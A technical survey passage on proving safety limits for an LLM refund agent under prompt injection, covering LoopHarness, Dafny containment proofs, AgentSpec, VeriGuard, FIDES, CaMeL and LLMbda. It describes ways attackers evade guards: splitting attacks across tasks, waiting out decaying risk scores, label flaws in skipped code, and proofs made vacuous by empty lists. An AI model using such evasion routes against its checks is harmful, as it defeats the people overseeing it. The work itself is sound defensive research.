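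The inequality is also an odd description of memory, because it pulls every starting state towards the same target. If ε is small, the summaries of two unrelated faults end up nearly identical. A useful version would need a different target for each fault or each customer's request.

Nobody appears to have established that α is below 1 for a real retrieval loop. This is hard to prove because the inequality has to hold in every state the agent can reach, and measurements on sample runs can only refute it. The language model may also return different outputs from the same state. And because the retriever returns only five passages, a tiny change in the query can replace the fifth with a completely different one. Counting such jumps as part of ε, along with the effect of any passage an attacker plants, may make ε/(1 − α) too large to be useful.

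A cruder limit on drift needs no such proof. The orchestration code could compare the embedding of each new query with that of the customer's original message and block any query beyond a fixed distance. This limit holds whatever the language model returns, but the distance between embeddings may not match the difference in meaning. It would also block some good searches. For example, a question about a kettle may properly lead to a search for the carrier's rules on damaged parcels, which is quite unlike the original message.

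### Harm over many tasks

An agent that works through the shop's inbox overnight runs its loop hundreds of times and keeps its memory from one request to the next. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual guards reset with every task. If a guard stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through in N attacked tasks is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. This chance first exceeds half at 14 tasks, when it is 51%.

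Independence is a strong assumption here too. In the researchers' own tests of an ordinary guard, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of runs with 5 tasks and 6.2% of runs with 10, close to what independence predicts. But the rate was still 6.2% in runs with 20 tasks, where independence predicts about 11%. Repeating an attack does not help against a guard with fixed rules, which blocks it every time.

However, an attacker may gain a lot by splitting an attack across tasks. A guard that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that a customer is repeatedly asking for another 200 euros on the same order. Keeping records between tasks helps only if the records differ between attacks and honest work. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a guard sees over a whole run has the same probability distribution in both cases, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable it is.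 To do better, the guard needs evidence from another source, such as the bank's own list of payments.

Their system, LoopHarness, is a layer of code around the agent that keeps its safety records for the whole run. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions (a refund to the wrong person, say) is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

no matter how many rounds the run has, where a round may include several tasks. The symbols have these meanings:

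- B is a budget. The code counts every irreversible action that breaks the written rules or comes with evidence of an attack, and it halts the run when the count reaches B.
- m is the largest number of irreversible actions that the agent can carry out in one round, and so between two checks of the budget.
- δ, which the paper writes as δ_M, concerns unauthorised actions that the written rules permit. It is the lowest probability, whatever has happened before, that a learned checker flags a round containing such an action. Any flag halts the run.

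At the last check before the halt, the count is at most B − 1. The agent can take at most m more actions before the next check, so the total number of rule-breaking actions never exceeds B + m − 1. (The token ceiling above has the same overshoot, with B = 100,000 and m = 8,000.) For actions that the rules permit, each bad round has a probability of at least δ of being the last. The expected number of bad rounds is therefore at most 1/δ, and each contains at most m actions, so the expected total is at most m/δ.

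With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the first part is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and the second is 2/0.5 = 4, so the bound is 8. At 200 euros per refund, the shop should expect to lose no more than 1,600 euros in a run.

Only m/δ depends on the learned checker. The other part of the bound holds even if an attacker controls the checker completely, provided that every irreversible action passes through the counting code and nothing can lower the count. It is a firm limit, whereas m/δ is an average, and the last part of the work, adding up partial guarantees, has to deal with such mixtures. With the numbers above, the rules-permitted actions alone could reach 8 or more with a probability of up to one in eight. If δ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, m/δ rises from 4 to 40 and the whole bound from 8 to 44.

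The learned part covers some of the most plausible attacks, such as the refund of 180 euros to the wrong person, but the shop can move such cases into the firm part by writing stricter rules. The budget covers only one run. If the staff restart the agent every morning with a fresh budget, the shop can lose the same amount every day. The validator similarly renewed the agent's allowance by giving it a new set of 36 calls.

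LoopHarness also keeps a risk score and can block sensitive actions while the score is high. If the score fades with time, an attacker can wait for it to fall. In one experiment, suspicious evidence set the score to 0.8, each quiet round multiplied it by 0.7, and the code blocked the sensitive action while the score was at least 0.5. Every attack failed after one quiet round, when the score was 0.56, but 97% succeeded after two, when it was 0.39. LoopHarness therefore stops the score from fading once the agent's run has broken any rule on a fixed list. With this change, no attack in the experiment succeeded after one, two or four quiet rounds.

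In the main test of 1,000 simulated attacks in runs of ten rounds, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against five simpler configurations. The agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks in matching runs without an attack. The gap is less impressive than it looks because each of the five kinds of attack broke a rule that a particular component of LoopHarness exists to check. Wu and colleagues present the test as a check on those rules, not as an estimate of how often new attacks would succeed. They also ran it with only one combination of language models. In a separate test with more conventional attacks on held-out tasks, no attack succeeded against LoopHarness, while the ordinary guard let through 6.2%.

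The value of δ remains unknown. Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the whole defence and tried 18 variations. None succeeded in the end, but in the worst variation the defence acted on only 50.8% of attempts, or 39.2% when the checker used the same language model as the agent. They warn against putting these numbers into the formula, because the percentages refer to all attempted attacks, while δ refers only to unauthorised actions that the rules permit. An attacker might also find a variation outside the 18 tested that the defence acts on even less often.

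A risk score that never fades can also let an attacker block legitimate work. When the simulated attacker's only aim was to raise the score and keep it there, none of the runs with LoopHarness completed all their tasks. In the shop, one hostile message could leave every later customer waiting for a member of staff. LoopHarness has no procedure for lowering the score. A safe one would need an authorised person to confirm that the danger is over, including that the agent's memory no longer contains anything the attacker planted.

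## Proving that no model output can cause a forbidden action

The limit of 36 model calls holds whatever the language model returns, because only the orchestration code can change the counter. *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, extends this argument from counters to rules about actions in general. Moon and Varshney compare their method to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the pressure to rise.

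### What the proof assumes about the language model

The proof treats the language model as a function and uses only one fact about it, the type of its result. For the refund agent, that type might allow six kinds of action:

- search(query)
- read(customer)
- refund(order, recipient, amount)
- email(customer, text)
- note(text)
- answer(text)

A parser turns the language model's raw text into one of these typed actions or reports a failed attempt. In the verification language Dafny, Moon and Varshney declare the language model as a method with a return type and no body. Dafny has no code to analyse there, so a proof about the loop that calls the method must hold for every value the method could return, which is the havoc assumption in practice. The possible values include a refund of a billion euros on an order that doesn't exist, and the possible sequences include any that an attacker who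 had read the shop's code would choose. The proof also covers a random language model, because each run still produces one of these sequences.

The guarantee therefore stays the same if the shop switches to a more capable or better-behaved language model.

### The policy and the three refinement conditions

An action is only a request to the code. When the code handles it, something may happen in the outside world, such as a payment, which the paper calls a boundary event. If the code refuses the request, the event is "no effect". One step of the agent therefore consists of the state s before it, the action a, the event e and the next state s′. The policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true only of permitted steps.

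For the limit of 200 euros on a single order, Π could require the following:

- If e is a payment of x euros, then a is a request to refund x euros, total(s) + x ≤ 200, and total(s′) = total(s) + x.
- If e is anything else, then total(s′) = total(s).

A rule about the total alone would miss code that pays without updating the total, or code that pays 150 euros when the language model's output specified 15.

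The proof uses two transition systems. The simple one stores only the total refunded on an order, while the detailed one follows the real code more closely. Suppose the shop's code keeps a ledger of past refunds on the order instead of a total, and adds them up before each payment. Connecting the two systems requires defining which states correspond and which events correspond. Here a total corresponds to any ledger that adds up to it, and "pay x" corresponds to a call to the payment system for x euros.

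The detailed system refines the simple one if three conditions hold:

- **R1.** The two starting states correspond.
- **R2.** Whenever the current states correspond and the detailed system takes a step on some action, the simple system can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding next state.
- **R3.** Whenever the simple step in such a pair satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies its own.

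The soundness theorem has one more premise, that every step of the simple system satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. Together, the premises imply that every step of the detailed system satisfies the policy too, however the language model chooses its actions.

### The induction for the 200-euro limit

We first prove the premise about the simple system. The total starts at 0. Suppose it is at most 200 at some point, and the language model returns an arbitrary action. If the action is a refund of x euros and total + x ≤ 200, the system pays x and the new total is still at most 200. If total + x is more than 200, the system refuses and the total stays the same. The other five kinds of action don't change the total. Every step therefore satisfies Π, and the total never exceeds 200.

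The proofs of the refinement conditions are just as short. The ledger starts empty, so its sum is 0 and R1 holds. For R2, suppose the ledger's sum equals the total. Both systems then make the same comparison, so they reach the same decision. If they pay, the total and the ledger's sum both rise by x, and if they refuse, neither changes. R3 holds because the two policies are identical except that one refers to the total and the other to the ledger's sum.

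The proof of the theorem takes any run of the detailed system and builds the matching run of the simple one. Suppose the language model searches once and then requests refunds of 150, 100 and 50 euros:

| Action | Payment | Ledger afterwards | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | none | empty | 0 |
| refund 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| refund 100 | refused | 150 | 150 |
| refund 50 | 50 | 150, 50 | 200 |

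R1 guarantees that the systems correspond before the first row, and R2 lets us fill in the last column one row at a time. That column is a run of the simple system on the actions that the language model chose, so every step in it satisfies the policy. R3 then guarantees that each row of the ledger satisfies the policy too. The argument holds for any actions in the first column and for a run of any length.

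For a rule this small, one could prove the limit for the ledger directly. The simple system is still useful because somebody has to read it and decide whether it describes what the shop wants. It also lets programmers redesign the ledger later and redo only the refinement.

Dafny would still accept the proof after some bad choices in the description. Suppose the type for refund amounts allows negative numbers. The language model could request a refund of −1,000 euros and then one of 1,200. The total goes from 0 to −1,000 to 200 and never exceeds the limit, but if the payment system ignores the negative payment, the shop has paid 1,200 euros. Two copies of the agent could also handle two of Anna's messages at the same moment, both find the ledger empty, and both pay 200 euros. The two systems above take one step at a time, so their proofs don't cover this case, and Moon and Varshney also leave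 concurrency out of their system.

The paper lists three possible sources of a safety failure in a deployed agent. The refinement proof may fail, in which case Dafny reports it. An effect may bypass the checked interface, which happens in practice. Or the policy may not express what people intended. The proof can still succeed in the last two cases, so the trusted base must include the policy and the claim of complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the checked interface. It also includes the parser, the definitions of which states and events correspond, and Dafny itself, but not the language model or its training.

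### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A developer describes a workflow as a graph, and the action a node returns determines which edge to follow to the next node. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only under a configured workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

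Language models wrote most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications, formal models and proofs, and repaired the proofs that failed. A language model that has seen the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which even unsafe code would satisfy. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property receives only a description of the interface and a template of rules, a restriction the paper calls an information barrier.

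The researchers tried two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agentic retrieval workflow, once with the barrier and once without. Dafny accepted every final proof. Once the formal material existed, checking it took only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because the step that writes the property also had to read the repository.

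Dafny also translated the verified code into Python. When the researchers ran the Python code on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. This is a test rather than a proof, but it is useful because the proof doesn't cover the translation.

The published theorem about files proves only that every recorded path starts with the path of the workspace folder. The path `/workspace/../payroll` meets this condition but points outside the folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the theorem does not rule out reading the payroll.

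As far as Moon and Varshney know, this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. Four runs on a deliberately small framework show that the method can work. It is not yet known whether it scales to interfaces with dozens of kinds of action, which they name as the next engineering test.

### A proved rule about an empty list

The paper's most instructive result is that some paths passed all three quality gates even though one of their safety rules had no content. Every specification had to pass these gates before the final proof attempt. The first requires Dafny to parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds. For the second, the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs, and Dafny must reject the result. For the third, a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, and Dafny must reject that too. Every path in all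 four runs passed all three gates.

In the retrieval workflow, the effect that needs control is reading a document. The workflow adds each document's identifier to a list called `docs_read` and is supposed to read only documents listed in `allowed_docs`. The template of rules had no such fields. The closest it had were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, with the rule

∀ t ∈ tool_calls: t ∈ allowed_tools

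With the barrier in place, the language model had no access to the implementation and used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents read, so the rule restricted documents, though under a misleading name. Without the barrier, the model distinguished `docs_read` from `tool_calls` and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, so the list was empty in every reachable state. Any rule about all members of an empty list is true, so Dafny proved this one, but the proof put no limit on which documents the agent could read.

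The same thing could easily happen to the refund agent. Suppose the template has a list called `payments` and a rule that its sum never exceeds 200, but the shop's code stores its payments in a list called `refunds`. If the formal model never adds anything to `payments`, the sum is always 0 and Dafny proves that 0 ≤ 200. The agent could refund 5,000 euros and the theorem would still be true.

The gates did not detect this because they test the general machinery of the proof, such as the step count and the recorded history. The proof relied on that machinery, so damaging it made the proof fail. None of the gates checks whether each safety rule restricts anything.

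Moon and Varshney propose the missing check but did not run it. For every rule, the pipeline should establish that the list in question is non-empty in some reachable state. For the refund agent, an engineer could ask a model checker to prove

G(payments = empty)

and hope that it fails. A healthy formal model produces a counterexample, such as a run with one refund of 50 euros. If the proof succeeds, the rule about payments is worthless.

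This check doesn't catch every weak rule. If the shop has two refund tools and `payments` records only one of them, the list isn't always empty and the check passes. A further test is to delete the 200-euro comparison from the code for each tool in turn and run the proof again. If Dafny still accepts the code, the specification doesn't depend on that comparison. Amaral and Mendes (2025) automated this kind of test in *MutDafny*, with 40 ways of introducing faults into Dafny programs. They applied it to 794 real programs, examined some of the undetected faults by hand, and found five weak specifications.

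Hardware engineers met the same problem decades ago. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues at IBM typically found 20% of formulas to be trivially true in the first verification runs of a design. Each one pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or its environment. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for such formulas. Bhardwaj and colleagues found nothing equivalent for the commands and test suites used as checks in most agent software, where a check that never constrains anything looks the same as one that always passes.

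### Why the interface has to be narrow

Suppose the shop's developers give the agent one more action, run(command), which executes any shell command. The havoc assumption now covers every possible string, including one that calls the payment system directly and one that deletes the ledger. The theorem still holds, but the formal model can record only that the agent ran a command, not whether it made a payment. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". To recover the 200-euro limit, the code would have to refuse every command, or someone would have to describe formally what each permitted command does on that machine. The terminal scripts in *MAGS* that turned out to be unsafe despite their accepted proofs suggest how hard this is.

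Developers can still check free-form actions before the agent executes them, but these checks rest on less reliable assumptions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies checkers that admit or refuse each action based on a threshold, where a stricter threshold lets fewer failures go unnoticed but blocks more useful actions. The paper assumes that the agent is buggy or hallucinating, not malicious, and relies on a sandbox to handle agents that game the check. But an injected instruction can turn a buggy agent into a hostile one halfway through a task. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states that, in general, such filters block only the violations that can be predicted from their description of the system.

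Narrowing the interface can also rule out harm that the policy does not cover. Π accepts a refund of 180 euros to Boris on Anna's order because it does not restrict the recipient. If the code takes the recipient from the login record, the action can shrink to refund(order, amount). Then no value of the type sends Anna's money to Boris, so there is no such request to refuse. The interface designer has to decide which choices the agent needs to make.

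The refund agent still decides whether to pay at all. Boris might write in about his own kettle, which works, and a planted passage might lead the agent to approve a refund. The payment goes to the person who asked, on his own order, and within the limit. The policy can't block it, because nothing in the state records whether the kettle is broken. Taking the decision away from the agent would prevent this, but the shop would then have little need for the agent.

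### Checking rules without verifying the framework

Most systems that check an agent's actions do not offer a proof about the loop. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, meaning his son. Before any transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A similar rule would have caught the refund to Boris on Anna's order. A response can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or ask the language model to reconsider. Under the havoc assumption, asking the model to reconsider offers no protection by itself, because the model might return anything.

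Wang and colleagues define precisely what their rules mean but prove no theorem about them, so the evidence comes from tests. The results depend a good deal on the interface. For a simulated household robot with named actions such as "pick" and "pour", the rules prevented every hazardous outcome in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes and runs Python, the rules must detect danger in source code. They flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79%) that the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions, or 91% excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault. For side-channel flaws (leaks through things like timing), they flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more often.

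Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, had more gaps. They caught 87.3% of the risky code, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in o1's examples. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. The paper reports that the robot rules caught 95.56% of risky tasks, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share caught, so the two numbers can't both be right.

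Checking rules added about 3 milliseconds to runs of the Python agent that lasted 25 seconds on average, so speed is no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

Other work proves parts of what AgentSpec only tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean 4, a proof assistant, to prove that its checker applies its rules correctly. In its example, an injected instruction makes an agent try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The checker denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account. Lean can then search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. The proof doesn't show that the customer wants the new call. For example, after the checker denies a refund of 350 euros, the search might propose 200 when the right amount was 35.

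The rules may also be too weak for their purpose. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by using induction in Lean to prove that a written policy preserves its intended invariants over runs of any length. Its benchmark policy has seven such invariants. For the shop's first attempt, which limited each refund to 200 euros, a proof of the invariant total ≤ 200 would fail, and the failure would draw attention to the 11 refunds before any customer found them. A third kind of theorem concerns the loop that applies the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves by induction over the agent's steps that every run complies with the rules if it starts in a well-formed state and doesn't end in an error.

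### Proved policy code with learned inputs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a request in plain language. A language model writes a policy function in Python, together with conditions that should hold before and after the function runs. The system then looks for ambiguities in the request, which the user can resolve, and tests the function. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

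{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. For the shop, the proof might establish that the function returns "deny" whenever the total plus the new amount exceeds 200.

Dantas and colleagues class VeriGuard as theorem proving, which is fair for the policy function but not for the whole system. While the agent runs, a second language model reads the agent's input and output, which may include the attacker's passage, and extracts the arguments for the function. If the agent requests 1,500 euros and the second model extracts 150, the proved function correctly approves a refund of 150, but the agent pays 1,500. Typed actions avoid this problem because the code can take the amount from the request it is about to execute.

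*SEVerA* constrains a learned step in another way, by sampling a language model's outputs until one meets a formal contract and using a verified fallback if none does. The final output therefore meets the contract for any input. A contract could guarantee that an extracted amount is a positive number, but it could guarantee that the amount is correct only if the code already had the correct amount to compare it with.

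The language model also writes the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check them by hand. If the conditions omit the running total, Nagini will verify a function that ignores it.

VeriGuard's security results are good, but they provide little evidence about the value of the proof. On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average without a defence, depending on the language model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. But none succeeded either when a language model judged each action against the policy, without any proved code. VeriGuard did finish more of the legitimate work than this method, with average task success of 57% to 85% compared with 40% to 68%. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof.

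When the system only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could still make the offending tool call. Blocking the call as well brought the success rate back to zero.

On a second benchmark, which covers what different users are allowed to do on websites, VeriGuard caught 99% of forbidden actions with two language models and 100% with a third. It can miss forbidden actions even when its policy function is proved to meet its conditions, because there is no proof that the function's arguments are extracted correctly or that the conditions match the rules.

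### What zero violations can establish

Nguyen's *VerAct* separates the two jobs more strictly. A language model proposes actions, and a symbolic checker decides whether they satisfy constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and required earlier steps. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded in 80.1% and violated no constraint. Guardrails that generate code reached only 15.4%. VeriGuard, which also generates code, did much better than that, but it was tested on different tasks, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank the systems.

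Nguyen also found that having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly through confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Ordinary code avoids both problems by setting a flag when the agent has read a file and keeping a running total of any amounts.

In this design, no proposal from the language model can cause a violation if the checker decides every constraint correctly and every action passes through it. The 28,080 episodes test whether those conditions held in the experiment. Treated only as an independent sample, they show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.011%, which would still allow one violation a day at the shop's 10,000 daily requests. Proving the two conditions would lower that bound to zero for the written constraints. Neither the episodes nor the proof would reveal a missing constraint.

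The results are much less clear-cut when software has to derive the constraints itself. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives specifications automatically and checks each proposed action against them with Prolog, a logic programming language. On 144 tasks, failures fell from 77% to 39%. The check is symbolic, as in VerAct, but it can block only what the derived specifications forbid.

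## Proving what retrieved text cannot influence

The 200-euro limit holds even if a hostile passage controls every decision the language model makes, but it still allows a refund for a working kettle. To rule out more, the shop has to prove a noninterference property, such as the earlier rule that retrieved text must not change who receives a refund.

### Noninterference for a random agent

An agent can break that rule without any attacker, because a language model that samples its output may choose differently on identical text. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Let t be everything the shop trusts, such as its standing instructions and the login record, and let u be all the text that outsiders could have written. Let D(t, u) be the probability distribution of the protected decision, say the address to which the agent sends an email. Noninterference requires

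D(t, u) = D(t, u′)

for every t and every pair of texts u and u′. Since u′ could be harmless, a hostile passage can't make any address more likely than it would have been anyway.

Agents with security checks need a weaker definition, because untrusted text can lead the code to stop a run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives one. It allows the outcome distributions for two untrusted texts to differ if a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. Stopped runs don't count as outcomes. Suppose that with text u the agent emails the customer in 90% of runs and stops in the other 10%. With text u′, the definition allows it to email the customer in 60% of runs and stop in 40%. The definition does not allow it to email the customer in 60% and Boris in 40%, because covering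 both cases would take a total of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

However, with u′ it may email Boris in 10% of runs and stop in the rest, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Hostile text can thus favour one decision by stopping runs that would have ended in another. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on this effect by showing that half the sum of the differences in probability, over all outcomes, is at most the average of the two stopping probabilities. In this example both are 50%. If neither text ever stops the agent, the distributions must be equal. A shop that relies on such a theorem should therefore record how often its checks stop a run.

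### Labels and the check before a tool call

The usual way to enforce such a property is to attach labels to every piece of data. An integrity label says whether untrusted text may have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label says whether the data is secret. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a trusted secret and an untrusted public text together make an untrusted secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read the data. If Anna and the staff may read one text, and the staff and the carrier may read another, only the staff may read a summary of both.

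The language model's output takes the combined label of everything in its input, since the code can't determine which parts the model used. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy. For actions with consequences, Costa and colleagues require the choice of tool and all the tool's arguments to be trusted. To protect secrets, they require that every recipient be allowed to read the data.

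Applied directly, the integrity rule would make the refund agent nearly useless. After the first search, the model's input contains untrusted passages, so all its later output is untrusted and the code blocks every email and refund.

The agent can avoid this by keeping the passages out of the main model's input. Suppose Anna asks whether she can get a new lid for her kettle, and one of the five passages is a help page with a hostile comment:

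1. The main model requests a search. The code stores the passages and shows the model only a name for them, `passages_1`.
2. The main model requests a draft based on `passages_1`. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the passages and writes the draft. The code stores it as `draft_1` with an untrusted label.
3. The main model requests email(Anna, `draft_1`). The code looks up the draft and checks the labels. The tool and the recipient are trusted, because the model chose them from an input that contained no passages. The policy allows the text of an email to be untrusted.

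The comment may have changed the draft, for example by adding a statement to Anna that the shop never replaces lids, or a link to a fake payment page. But it can't cause the agent to send the email to Boris or add a refund. A stricter policy could require the email's text to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't use anything from the help pages.

### FIDES

This procedure closely follows FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. FIDES hides a tool's result only when showing it would make the label of the main model's input more restrictive. The main model can request hidden text, which raises the label of its whole input. It can also query the second model and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The label records this type, so a policy can allow untrusted yes-or-no answers in places where it blocks untrusted free text.

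The formal claim, explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, the publicly visible effects of any given sequence of steps don't depend on secrets, but the choice of sequence still may. For example, if the agent looks something up on the carrier's website only when the customer's file mentions suspected fraud, the carrier can infer the suspicion from the visit, even if the query contains nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues accept this because they consider noninterference too restrictive. It would essentially forbid every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret. Their definition treats the language model as a deterministic function. It covers only secrets, so the protection against hostile passages comes from the label check itself.

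They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either. Hiding the passages therefore matters mainly for usefulness, as the percentages of tasks completed without an attack show:

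| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with checks, while the basic agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points. Both models are now old, and a newer one would probably use the hidden variables better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

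The guarantee assumes that every label is correct and that the user's message is trustworthy. The shop can't assume its user's message is trustworthy, because the user is a customer asking for money. It can still take the recipient from the login record, but it should label Anna's claim that her kettle is broken as untrusted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed, fixes the agent's plan even earlier. One language model writes a whole program from the user's request alone. For Anna's question the program might be

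```
passages = search("replacement kettle lid")
draft = ask_reader("Answer the customer's question", passages)
email(customer, draft)
```

where `ask_reader` calls a second model that can read untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the label of each value and checks the labels before each tool call. By the time the hostile comment arrives, the program is finished, so the comment can't add a line to it.

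This separation stops many attacks even without labels. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting need a tool call or file read that a program for the task would never contain, leaving 47 for which labels matter.

CaMeL has no theorem comparable to noninterference, and Garby and colleagues report that its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They also found flaws that a proof would have exposed. One of them concerns code that the interpreter skips. In a refund program it could look like this:

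```
pay = true
if says_not_covered(passages): pay = false
if pay: refund(order, 180)
```

If the passages say that the damage isn't covered, the interpreter sets `pay` to false and labels it untrusted. Otherwise, it skips that assignment and `pay` keeps its trusted label, so the refund passes the check even though the value of `pay` depends on the passages. Another flaw is that CaMeL retries failed programs in ordinary code outside the interpreter. Whether a check stopped an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and nothing tracks how many bits leak over repeated attempts.

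CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. With label checks, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, and no attack succeeded. Without them, it completed 32 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and five attacks succeeded. Some of the attacked runs never finished, so they count as neither successful nor failed attacks. Part of the gap between 77% and 37.5% probably comes from the choice of tasks, since several banking tasks tell the agent to act on what a file says.

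### What the LLMbda calculus proves

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the language model, and every rule of the language passes the labels on. They prove their version of noninterference for every LLMbda program that doesn't deliberately relabel data, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the language model.

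The proof uses a second version of the language, which skips a computation as soon as its label becomes untrusted and puts a blank value in its place. Let μ and μ′ be the agent's distributions of trusted outcomes for two untrusted texts, and let ω and ω′ be the corresponding distributions in the skipping version. Skipping never makes a trusted outcome less likely, so μ ≤ ω and μ′ ≤ ω′. The skipping version never uses an untrusted value, so ω = ω′. This single distribution covers both μ and μ′, as the definition requires.

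To handle the problem of skipped code, LLMbda's interpreter stops the run if a step that depends on untrusted text would add to a conversation that still counts as trusted. The theorem therefore has to allow for stopped runs.

The proof holds however the language model reacts to hostile text, as long as developers label every source correctly and check labels in every sensitive tool. The proof also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues describe as a limitation.

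### When the next search depends on the last one

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Many retrieval tasks are not data independent. Suppose a passage says that the importer's terms apply to kettles bought before March. The agent now needs to search for those terms, but it knows this only from untrusted text, so it must either let that text influence its next action or stop.

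A program can let retrieved text influence some of the agent's steps. For example, it can have the model without tools write the next query, up to ten times, before emailing the draft to the customer. A hostile passage can then influence what else the agent reads, and perhaps bring in more hostile passages, but it can't change the recipient. The shop must also make sure the queries don't carry customer data to an outside search engine.

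Steering becomes a problem when the agent's action has to depend on the text it retrieves. Whether Anna should get a refund, a new lid or a refusal depends on the policy in the passages, so the check must either block the refund or allow one that untrusted text has influenced. When Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks, 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks depended on data in this way, but 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks did. Garby and colleagues cite a similar problem with TypeGuard, another system that tracks information flow, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers observe that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

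The shop could avoid some of these restrictions by splitting its corpus. If one index contains only policies that staff wrote, its results are trusted, and the agent can freely follow references from one policy to the next. Labelling each passage in a mixed index wouldn't achieve this. A search returns only five passages, so a planted comment can push the right policy off the list, which means untrusted text can affect even which staff passages the agent sees. The formal rule in FIDES covers this case by giving a tool's result the combined label of everything the tool may have read, which for a mixed index is always untrusted. The separate index helps only while nobody plants a false policy in it, and a false policy that looks harmless requires a different kind of guarantee.

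### Endorsement

Endorsement means deliberately changing a label from untrusted to trusted. The refund agent could ask the model that has no tools whether the policy covers Anna's damage, endorse the yes or no, and pay if the answer is yes. An attacker who controls that answer decides whether the shop pays 180 euros. The usual justification for endorsement is that a choice among n fixed answers carries at most log₂ n bits, which is only one bit here. But the bits add up, since ten such answers can select any of 1,024 combinations.

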